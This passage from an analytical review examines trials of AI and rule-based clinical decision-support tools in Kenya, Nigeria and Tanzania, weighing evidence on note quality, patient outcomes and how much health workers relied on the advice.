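Officers can easily reject these mistakes, and are right to, but the mistakes could also make them distrust sound advice. An officer who has just read a note about a fictitious circumcision may skim the next answer and miss a correct warning about a drug dose. The same officer may still overlook less visible errors that matter more, such as the choice of a familiar but unsuitable antibiotic. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar loss of trust in their forecasting experiments.

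Agweyu and colleagues favour this explanation and cite the study by Obong'o and colleagues, which they say found that users lost confidence in the tool when its answers did not fit local conditions. The interviews partly support this. Clinicians among the 42 staff in the study complained that the tool recommended medicines that Kenya does not stock and tests that their clinics rarely perform. Some said its advice on rehydration and diabetes departed from national protocols, and four said it misidentified medicines, for example by mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

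But the same study found that trust grew overall. Clinicians described early scepticism that faded with training and support from colleagues, and use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. They rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up may be little more than politeness, and people can use a tool often without acting on its advice. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with widespread distrust, and neither study shows that bad local fit caused clinicians to ignore the 362 pieces of helpful guidance. Penda's records could help test this, since they would show whether clinicians followed less of the tool's good advice in the days after it made a glaring mistake.

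## Kenya, 2025: an AI tool that checked every visit

In January 2025, a version of AI Consult that ran automatically during every visit replaced the button. Researchers tested it in a quality-improvement study and a smaller trial that followed patients for two weeks. Each study included about a hundred clinical officers.

### How the tool worked

Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back. Korom and colleagues report that Penda instead chose to run the check after each of the record's five parts: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, and medicines. When a clinician finishes typing in one part and clicks elsewhere, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o,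 without identifying details. It adds instructions for that stage of the visit, including local guidelines and sample cases. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

Green appears as a tick and requires no action. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it as it is. After a change, the model runs again, and the red alert usually disappears if the problem is fixed.

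Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes one such alert in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

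The redesign also changed when clinicians could get advice. With the button, they could ask for it before writing anything down, but now it came only after they had entered something. The soldier-slide experiments suggest that people who commit to an answer before seeing advice tend to keep it, so this order should reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance. The compulsory red window works in the opposite direction, because it makes a warning hard to miss.

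### Setting the threshold for an alert

To avoid alert fatigue, Penda controlled how often alerts appeared by rewriting GPT-4o's instructions and examples. Missing vital signs continued to trigger red alerts because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. These alerts were reasonable, but satisfying them would have required much fuller notes than clinicians normally wrote, so Penda relaxed the rule. The final instructions reserve red alerts for serious omissions, such as a missing abdominal examination in a patient with possible appendicitis, and exclude minor ones, such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat.

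With a higher threshold, some important warnings appear as yellow bells, which clinicians can ignore. The alert about Njeri's patient was one of these.

Thresholds set by wording are also imprecise. For a patient with breathing trouble and no recorded respiratory rate, one passage of the instructions calls for yellow and another for red. Some false alarms remained after the tuning. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after documenting that the patient vomited everything. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

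### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

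| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the tool reduced treatment errors from about 57% of visits to 49%. By the raters' standard, about half of the patients still received flawed treatment.

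OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and supplied seven of the authors. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, random disagreement would make a real difference between the groups harder to detect and would be unlikely to create a false one.

A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. The largest improvement was in the history, where the rating depends heavily on how much the clinician writes down. However, the raters also found unsuitable medicines in fewer of the visits with the tool (52% compared with 59%), which is harder to explain by longer notes.

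### Alerts left in red

For the clinicians without access, AI Consult logged its colours without displaying them. This let Penda compare how often each group ended a visit "in red", meaning that the last check on some part of the record was still red. The hidden alerts also show how many problems clinicians fix unprompted, which the 2024 audit could not measure.

At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so displaying the alerts changed very little. Refusal was only part of the reason. The software was also slow, red windows did not always appear, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

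Penda fixed the software and began coaching its staff in March. Experienced colleagues in each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits. Managers asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, and told them how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13% in the coached period. The software also became faster and clinicians gained experience over the same period, so the separate effect of coaching is unknown. The coaching did not reach everyone, and the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved began to leave more of them unresolved again towards the end.

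Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts. The share of their visits with a red alert on the first draft fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians in the other group, who never saw the alerts, had a red alert on the first draft in about 47% of visits and still had one at the end in 40%, so they cleared about one in six unprompted. At that rate, the group with the tool would have gone from 35% to about 30%, but it ended at 20%. By this rough estimate, about half of the 20-point gap between the groups came from better first drafts and the other half from acting on alerts.

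Korom and colleagues interpret the better first drafts as learning. Some clinicians may have learned only what to type to keep the screen green. But first-draft red alerts on treatment also fell, by 10 to 15 points. To avoid those alerts, a clinician has to prescribe differently, or at least justify the prescription better.

### What the coaching rewarded

Penda's ranking of its clinicians rewarded them for accepting alerts, whether or not the alerts were right. A clinician who rejected a mistaken alert left the visit in red and looked worse than a colleague who accepted it. In Berger and colleagues' terms, the coaching worked on clinicians' willingness to take advice but did little to improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

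How much harm this could do depends on how often the alerts were wrong, and the raters' judgements give some idea of that. The table shows how often they found an error in visits that ended in each colour, including visits where the clinician never saw the colour.

| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
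| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The alert colours helped predict whether the raters would find an error in diagnosis or treatment. But the raters found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis, so some clinicians who ignored those alerts were probably right. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests, although few visits ended with a red alert on tests.

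A third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment contained a treatment error. A clinician who sees the tick may stop looking for errors, which would be over-reliance on advice to do nothing. The study did not measure whether this happened.

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the roll-out. In six of them, three from each group, following the alerts might have prevented or reduced harm. One of these six was about an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen who died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. None of the 12 reports involved advice that created a new danger.

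### The randomized trial

The patient trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the roll-out ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Of the officers, 52 had the tool and 51 did not. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the analysis, and two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

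Research assistants called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Kenyan family physicians then judged whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. Treatment failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the tool. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

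The two results point in opposite directions probably because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers to each group. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients were in the tool group, the tool looks bad in the raw totals even if it helps everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

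| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but the failure rate for all clinics combined is higher with the tool than without it. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

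The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it is still compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect in the tool's favour at 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

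The trial also provides the best data from live care in Kenya on clinicians' reliance on AI advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe in 918, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. A flow diagram in the paper shows what the clinicians did with each kind of advice.

| Advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
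|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (918) | 180 (19.6%) | 532 (58.0%) | 206 (22.4%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15.0%) | 25 (62.5%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| Unsafe (42) | 9 (21.4%) | 16 (38.1%) | 17 (40.5%) |
| All (1,000) | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) |

Clinicians followed 78% of the safe advice at least partly and 60% of the unsafe advice, which gives a selectivity of 18 points. If only fully followed advice counts, selectivity is about −2 points. Clinicians rejected unsafe advice outright more often than safe advice, but they were no less likely to follow it fully. Because there were only 42 unsafe alerts, the 18-point figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 33 points, and the interval would be wider if some clinicians account for several of the alerts.

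The 60% is close to the 58% adoption rate for harmful advice in the 2024 audit, but it is easier to interpret. In the audit, clinicians could "adopt" harmful advice that matched a plan they already had. A red alert appears because GPT-4o has flagged a problem in what the clinician wrote, so following it normally means changing something. Clinicians would have made some of those changes anyway, as the hidden alerts in the earlier study showed. For example, a clinician may have been about to enter a missing temperature when the window opened. Such changes inflate the acceptance rates for both safe and unsafe advice, and without hidden alerts the trial cannot measure by how much.

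### What "unjustified" means

The physicians judged the clinician's response to the alert unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, but the details do not support the conclusion that poor judgement was widespread.

| Clinician's response | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully (195) | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly (573) | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed (232) | 18 | 214 |

The physicians approved of 92% of the clinicians who followed the advice fully, 15% of those who followed it partly and 8% of those who did not follow it. Their verdicts therefore add little information beyond whether the clinician complied. Clinicians followed safe advice fully in 180 cases, and the physicians judged full compliance justified in 180 cases. The equal counts may be a coincidence, but they would also result if the physicians had rated the advice and then approved of any response that matched their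 rating.

Two thirds of the unjustified responses were partial compliance, which can be sensible. Korom and colleagues give an example from the earlier study, of a two-year-old with vomiting whose blood test showed anaemia. The red alert recommended investigating the cause, considering iron studies and including the anaemia in the plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. This was strictly partial compliance, but it dealt with the main omission. The alert covered only the anaemia, and a diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the notes although the child's test for streptococcus was negative.

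The physicians rated decisions rather than their results, so a response they labelled unjustified may not have been harmful. The label also does not show whether the clinician held back for a practical reason, such as a patient refusing a test. The strongest evidence of under-reliance is the 206 safe alerts that clinicians did not follow at all, though they may have had good reasons for not following some of them.

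### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Patients did not clearly benefit, but this could be consistent with the better ratings for several reasons.

Agweyu and colleagues explain that clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a written plan could improve without any change in what the clinician did or told the patient. Measures closer to patient care differed little between the groups. Among patients with a fever whose antibiotic treatment the researchers assessed, 42% received correct treatment with the tool and 46% without it. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were also about as common in both groups. These comparisons are imprecise, but they show no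 sign of the improvement seen in the ratings. The exception was antibiotic spending, which was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, after adjustment. The model cost about 4 cents per patient.

Reviewers who read only the record cannot tell whether it describes the patient correctly. The Nigerian trial in the next section examined this problem directly.

Better care may not change patients' outcomes within the trial's 14 days. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. A child with a cold recovers with or without an unnecessary antibiotic. Other benefits take much longer to appear, as when treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later.

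Better care can even worsen the measured outcome. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expected an antibiotic and left without one may have gone elsewhere to get it. The trial counted returning with unresolved symptoms as a failure, so a clinician who followed a correct alert and withheld a drug could have added to the failures.

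### Explaining the null result

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They write that failures were rarer than they expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, as planned. Their assumption that the tool would halve this rate was unrealistic. Under the trial's other assumptions, detecting an odds ratio of 0.77 would take about 40,000 patients, more than four times as many as it had. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take 139,000. According to the paper, detecting a difference in rarer events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000.

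Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's clinics were already too good to improve much. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and an earlier rule-based system had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. This explanation is less convincing, because the raters in the quality-improvement study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, which suggests there was still plenty of room for improvement.

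Contamination between the groups may have hidden some of the benefit. A software error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool, but only for 45 visits. The earlier roll-out is a more likely source. Unless the trial assigned clinicians to the same groups again, about half of its control clinicians had already used the tool for up to 11 weeks, and many had received coaching. If they kept the habits that had reduced their first-draft alerts, the trial compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who had already learned something from it. But the notes differed clearly between the groups, so contamination cannot have removed the whole contrast.

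Partial uptake probably mattered too. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the earlier study the alerts had little effect until Penda coached its staff. Clinicians in the trial may also have spent less effort on the alerts. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits with many alerts. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, although the two studies may have measured time differently.

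It is less likely that harm from bad advice cancelled out the help from good advice. Among the 1,000 red alerts, clinicians followed safe advice at least partly in 712 cases and unsafe advice in 25, so to cancel out the benefit, the unsafe advice would have had to do far more harm per case than the safe advice prevented. The researchers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths during the trial to the tool, although a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

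By the same counts, if more coaching had led clinicians to follow every red alert at least partly, they would have acted on 206 more pieces of safe advice and 17 more pieces of unsafe advice. That would be worthwhile if a piece of safe advice helps about as much as a piece of unsafe advice harms, but those 17 were the only pieces of unsafe advice that clinicians had rejected completely.

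## Nigeria: health workers revising care plans after AI feedback

The Kenyan raters judged notes about patients they had never met, and in the 2024 audit it was often unclear what a clinician had intended before reading the advice. A trial in Kano, northern Nigeria, addressed both problems. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers write a complete care plan before an LLM commented on it. Physicians then examined the same patients before rating the plans.

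### Two plans for every patient

The trial covered 660 visits between January and May 2025 at two private clinics, with 21 community health extension workers. At each visit, a worker interviewed and examined the patient, then recorded a diagnosis, tests, medicines and advice. Test results were not yet available, so the worker could make a prescription conditional, for instance an antimalarial only if the malaria test was positive.

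The record system then sent the plan to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, according to the trial's registration record, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). The model's instructions were to give the short, high-priority feedback that a supervising physician might give. They included a list of the tests the clinics could run and a warning against tests of little value. The worker read the feedback and could revise the plan.

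A physician saw the patient separately, wrote an independent plan and provided the treatment, so neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms whom the physician had not already tested. That evening or the next day, the physician read the results and rated the worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without knowing which had been revised.

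### What the random order achieved

Every worker received feedback on every patient, so the researchers did not randomize access to the tool. They randomized which of the two plans the physician read first. In the first few weeks a software error always put the original plan first. The researchers discarded the physicians' ratings from that period and kept those from the remaining 491 visits. Ratings survive for only 450 of these, probably because of a month-long server disruption that Abaluck (2025) describes in *Replication Package for Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

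The order mattered because physicians were 7 percentage points less likely to pick whichever plan they read first as the less harmful of the two. In the correctly randomized visits, they picked the revised plan 3 points more often than the original. If the original had always come first, the lead would have appeared to be 10 points.

Comparing two plans for the same patient removes all differences between patients and between workers, so a few hundred visits are enough to detect fairly small effects. The comparison measures how reading the feedback and reconsidering together changed what the worker wrote. It cannot separate the two, because no worker reconsidered a plan without feedback, and some might have corrected mistakes anyway. It also cannot show any effect on health, since nobody carried out either plan.

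### Satisfied workers and unimpressed physicians

After reading the feedback, workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. In 95% of encounters they reported that the feedback had helped them provide better care. They reported a medical error in the feedback in 0.5% of encounters, or about three of 642.

The physicians found treatment errors in 64% of the original plans, and this share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after revision (95% confidence interval for the reduction roughly −2 to 4 points). This null result is more informative than the one in the Kenyan patient trial because the interval rules out a large benefit.

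After the AI feedback, the share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that lacked needed care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. Diagnoses did not improve, and tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

The workers' satisfaction was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in slides that share the registration record's title, report that physicians judged the revised plan more harmful than the original in 14% of cases. Workers denied in only 5% of encounters that the feedback had improved care, so they were probably satisfied in most of the cases where the physicians thought the plan had got worse. Penda's clinicians were similarly uncritical when they rated AI Consult's answers, and in both settings the ratings varied too little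 to show which answers were good.

The survey form required workers to describe any error they reported, which may explain some of the missing error reports. When they left the study, 10 of 18 workers agreed that the LLM's answers had contained errors, so they had noticed more errors than they had logged. Yet 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice.

### More tests, but hardly more cases found

The laboratory results provide a check on the plans that is independent of anyone's opinion. The table shows how many tests each plan called for and how many true cases those tests would have found. It counts patients without relevant symptoms as free of the condition, unless a test the physician ordered showed otherwise.

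| | Patients with the condition | Original plan | Revised plan | Physician's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 of 575 | 313 tests, 13 cases | 290 tests, 12 cases | 138 tests, 9 cases |
| Urinary infection | 15 of 354 | 27 tests, 2 cases | 41 tests, 3 cases | 14 tests, 3 cases |
| Anaemia | 49 of 449 | 41 tests, 4 cases | 65 tests, 5 cases | 20 tests, 4 cases |

Dropping malaria tests was mostly sensible, because the trial took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare. The extra tests for urinary infection and anaemia were almost all negative. Across the three conditions, the tests in the original plans would have detected 19 of 79 cases, and those in the revised plans 20.

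Only one of the 24 additional anaemia tests would have found a case, whereas testing 24 of these patients at random would have found two or three on average. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the feedback directed workers to the anaemic patients. The extra tests may still have been worth ordering, since a urine test costs about 50 US cents and a missed infection can cost far more.

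Treatment for the three conditions did not improve significantly either. It was wrong in 7.4% of the original plans and about 7.0% of the revised ones. There was little room for improvement because most workers had already made their prescriptions conditional on a positive test.

### Why reviewers of the notes were more favourable

Three academic physicians from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, all with postgraduate training in family medicine, reviewed the notes for 59 patients. Two of them rated each case without knowing which plan was the worker's revision. The researchers had chosen these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

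| Effect of the feedback, same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error | −16 points (−24 to −7) | −4 points (−13 to 6) |
| Plan rated the less harmful of the two | +25 points (12 to 38) | −7 points (−30 to 16) |

The intervals for the on-site physicians are wide, so some of the divergence may be due to chance. But the physicians did not prefer the revised plans, even though the choice of patients should have favoured those plans in their ratings. When researchers select cases because the original plan was rated very badly, some of those ratings will be too harsh by chance, and the revised plan will look better by comparison.

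Abaluck and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Their paper includes the feedback on one such patient, a woman with a painful leg joint and a reading of 163/107. The worker had prescribed naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. Although the model had been instructed to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, its feedback began with her blood pressure. It recommended confirming the reading and, if it stayed high, treating it before giving the painkiller.

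Someone reading this patient's notes sees a serious omission corrected, but a physician who has met her may think that she came about her leg and is unlikely to take blood-pressure tablets for years. The researchers suggest such explanations, but they also note that the academic reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. Neither a malaria test nor a two-week follow-up could settle this disagreement. Similarly, Agweyu and colleagues found in Kenya that raters preferred notes written with the tool, although patients did not clearly fare better.

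### Did the workers filter the advice?

To find out why the plans improved so little, the researchers used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to list every change the feedback recommended. GPT-5 classified each change by whether it would move the worker's plan towards the physician's or away from it. It then compared the original and revised plans to judge whether the worker had followed each recommendation.

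The AI feedback contained 3.8 recommended changes per patient. Of these, 53% would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would take it further away, and the rest would do neither. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, only slightly more than the 53% among all recommendations. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the "human in the loop" does not filter out the less helpful advice.

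Acceptance rates from the same data are more mixed. The table treats advice as right if it would move the health worker's plan towards the physician's, and wrong if it would move it away. Counts are per 100 patients.

| Type of recommendation | Followed, towards physician's plan | Followed, away from physician's plan | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 25.2 of 48.8 (52%) | 15.0 of 42.9 (35%) | 17 points |
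| Laboratory tests | 17.8 of 36.9 (48%) | 21.9 of 48.6 (45%) | 3 points |
| Other advice | 12.2 of 36.2 (34%) | 1.8 of 15.7 (11%) | 22 points |
| History and examination | 17.8 of 73.3 (24%) | 5.0 of 21.9 (23%) | 1 point |
| All | 73.9 of 198.0 (37%) | 44.4 of 132.4 (34%) | 4 points |

This comparison counts only recommendations to change a plan the worker had already written, so, unlike the 2024 audit in Kenya, it is not inflated by prior agreement. If the recommendations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9 to 25 points for prescriptions and −5 to 12 points for laboratory tests. The true intervals are wider because the same 21 workers made all the decisions.

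### How pooling hides the filtering

Selectivity is 17 points for prescriptions and 22 for other advice, but only 4 overall. This is partly because workers did so little to filter advice on history and examination or on laboratory tests, and partly because the mix of advice types differed between good and bad recommendations. Advice on history and examination, which workers seldom followed, made up 37% of the good recommendations and 17% of the bad. Advice on laboratory tests, which they accepted almost half the time, made up 19% of the good and 37% of the bad.

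Bad advice was therefore concentrated in the types of recommendation that workers readily accepted, and good advice in the types they usually rejected. If good and bad recommendations had the same mix of types, overall selectivity would be about 10 points instead of 4. The unequal clinics in the Kenyan patient trial distorted its raw totals in the same way.

Workers may have filtered suggestions for tests poorly because a test seems harmless. Even a worker who doubts that a patient is anaemic has little reason to object to checking. The low figures for history and examination may partly reflect how GPT-5 measured compliance. If a worker asked the suggested question, heard "no" and wrote nothing down, the revised plan would look as though the worker had ignored the advice.

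For prescriptions, the workers did better by choosing among the AI's recommendations than they would have by accepting them all. Per 100 patients, they accepted 10 more changes that moved their plans towards the physician's than changes that moved them away, compared with 6 more if they had accepted every recommendation. For other advice they were too cautious, with a net gain of 10 where full acceptance would have gained about 21. These figures count every recommendation equally, though some surely matter more than others, but they show that workers also missed improvements by relying on the AI too little. Overall, workers declined 63% of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's.

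### How far to trust the classification

These calculations treat the physician's plan as correct, but the physicians' tests would have found only 16 of the 79 cases in the earlier table, fewer than the workers' tests would have found. A recommendation to test for anaemia could therefore count as bad advice even if the patient was anaemic. The physicians and the academic reviewers also barely agreed on which plans would cause short-term harm.

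Random classification errors make people look less selective than they are. If one recommendation in five were mislabeled, regardless of whether the worker followed it, measured selectivity would be only about 60% of the true figure. The workers may therefore have filtered recommendations better than the table suggests.

GPT-5's judgements may also contain systematic errors. It rated 96% of the original plans as likely to cause short-term harm, while the physicians rated 52% that way. When it judged whether workers had followed each recommendation, the list it was given apparently showed which recommendations agreed with the physician, which could have influenced its answers. An earlier classification of the feedback, which Sautmann and colleagues present as preliminary, found 2.8 recommended changes per patient instead of 3.8.

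Other counts in the paper allow a partial check. By GPT-5's classification, workers followed about 4 more test recommendations per 100 patients that conflicted with the physician's plan than that agreed with it. A direct comparison of malaria, urine and anaemia tests gives a similar result, with 3.5 more mismatches with the physician's plan per 100 patients after the feedback than before.

For prescriptions, the classification does not match a direct count of medicines. It implies that the changes health workers adopted brought their plans closer to the physician's, by a net 10 changes per 100 patients. But by the direct count, the plans they revised after filtering the feedback included 4.7 more medicines that the physician had not prescribed and omitted only 1.2 fewer that the physician had. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that when the feedback recommended unnecessary medicines, it tended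 to recommend several at once. GPT-5 may also have counted as improvements some corrections, such as a changed dose, that a count of medicines would miss.

The original design included a better test of over-reliance. Before the trial, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) filed an analysis plan, also titled *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, under which academic reviewers would look for mistakes in the feedback and judge whether following a mistake had made the worker's plan worse. That would measure over-reliance by doctors' judgement instead of by distance from one physician's plan, but the 2026 paper does not report the reviewers' answers.

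The conclusion that workers did not filter out bad advice is well supported by the available evidence for laboratory tests. For prescriptions the evidence is mixed, and even on the reading favourable to the workers, they accepted a third of the bad recommendations and rejected nearly half of the good ones. The conclusion is too strong for other advice, where workers followed good recommendations three times as often as bad ones.

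### Poor advice and plans that nobody carried out

In their preliminary analysis, Sautmann and colleagues counted 3.7 differences per patient between the worker's original plan and the physician's. The feedback addressed fewer than a tenth of these differences, so better filtering could have had only a limited effect.

Some of the poor feedback resulted from what the workers had written down. The researchers reran the model, replacing the worker's description of the patient's symptoms and signs with the physician's but keeping the worker's diagnosis and plan. Test recommendations that agreed with the physician rose from 37 to about 47 per 100 patients, and those that departed from the physician's plan fell from 49 to 42. Prescription recommendations hardly changed, and the feedback still contained more than one recommendation per patient that departed from the physician's plan.

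In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That is a broad conclusion for a study of one small 2024 model in two clinics. A current model would probably give better advice, which could raise the benefit even if workers were no better at filtering out bad advice.

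The workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans. This may have made them less careful, or more willing to add tests, since no patient would have to pay for them. But the researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, which should have encouraged them to check it. Many of the cases were beyond their usual work, and they said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. The trial therefore cannot show whether the same workers would filter advice better or worse when treating patients on their own.

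One worker responded to sound advice by doing the opposite, a mistake that does not fit neatly under either over-reliance or under-reliance. The feedback advised making sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the antimalarial drug. This patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been the right treatment by luck. For any of the 560 patients without malaria, the same change would have meant an unnecessary drug, with no test to prevent it.

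## Tanzania and Rwanda: rule-based algorithms and test results for sick children

The tools in Kenya and Nigeria ran on LLMs, but many African clinics use simpler decision aids that apply fixed rules, so the same answers always lead to the same advice. Trials of these tools have followed tens of thousands of children, and one shows in which direction health workers depart from the advice.

### How a tablet turns answers into a prescription

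Most of the rules come from Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a set of World Health Organization guidelines that health workers traditionally consult in a paper booklet. They often skip steps. *A mixed methods protocol to evaluate the effect and cost-effectiveness* (Blanchet, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) cites an evaluation in Burkina Faso in which health workers checked only 28% of children for three danger signs and classified only 15% of children correctly.

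ePOCT+, a tool from Swiss, Tanzanian and Rwandan researchers, takes the health worker through the guidelines on a tablet. It also uses three tests that small clinics often lack: a finger clip that measures blood oxygen, a haemoglobin test for anaemia, and a test for C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation and can help to show whether a child needs an antibiotic.

Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with a fever. In simplified form, the visit goes like this:

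1. The nurse enters the child's age, weight and main complaint.
2. The tablet asks about danger signs, such as convulsions or being unable to drink, and about cough, diarrhoea and ear pain. The child has none of these.
3. The tablet asks for a malaria test, which is negative.
4. With no obvious cause for the fever, the tablet asks for a CRP test. A high result would point towards a bacterial infection and an antibiotic, but this child's is low.
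5. The tablet proposes a diagnosis of probable viral fever, with treatment for the fever and no antibiotic.
6. The nurse accepts or rejects the diagnosis, can add other medicines by hand, and records on the last page whether she prescribed an antibiotic.

Some of the rules are very short. In ePOCT+, diarrhoea that has lasted less than 14 days leads directly to a diagnosis of acute diarrhoea, as *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* explains. The advice can still be wrong because a rule doesn't suit the child or the nurse entered a wrong answer.

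### Far fewer antibiotics

The DYNAMIC project tested whether ePOCT+ could reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, which contributes to antibiotic resistance. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a cluster-randomized trial in 40 Tanzanian primary care facilities. Half the facilities received ePOCT+, the tests and regular mentoring, and the other half continued usual care. The trial covered 44,306 consultations with children under 15 over 11 months. Most of the health workers were clinical officers or nurses.

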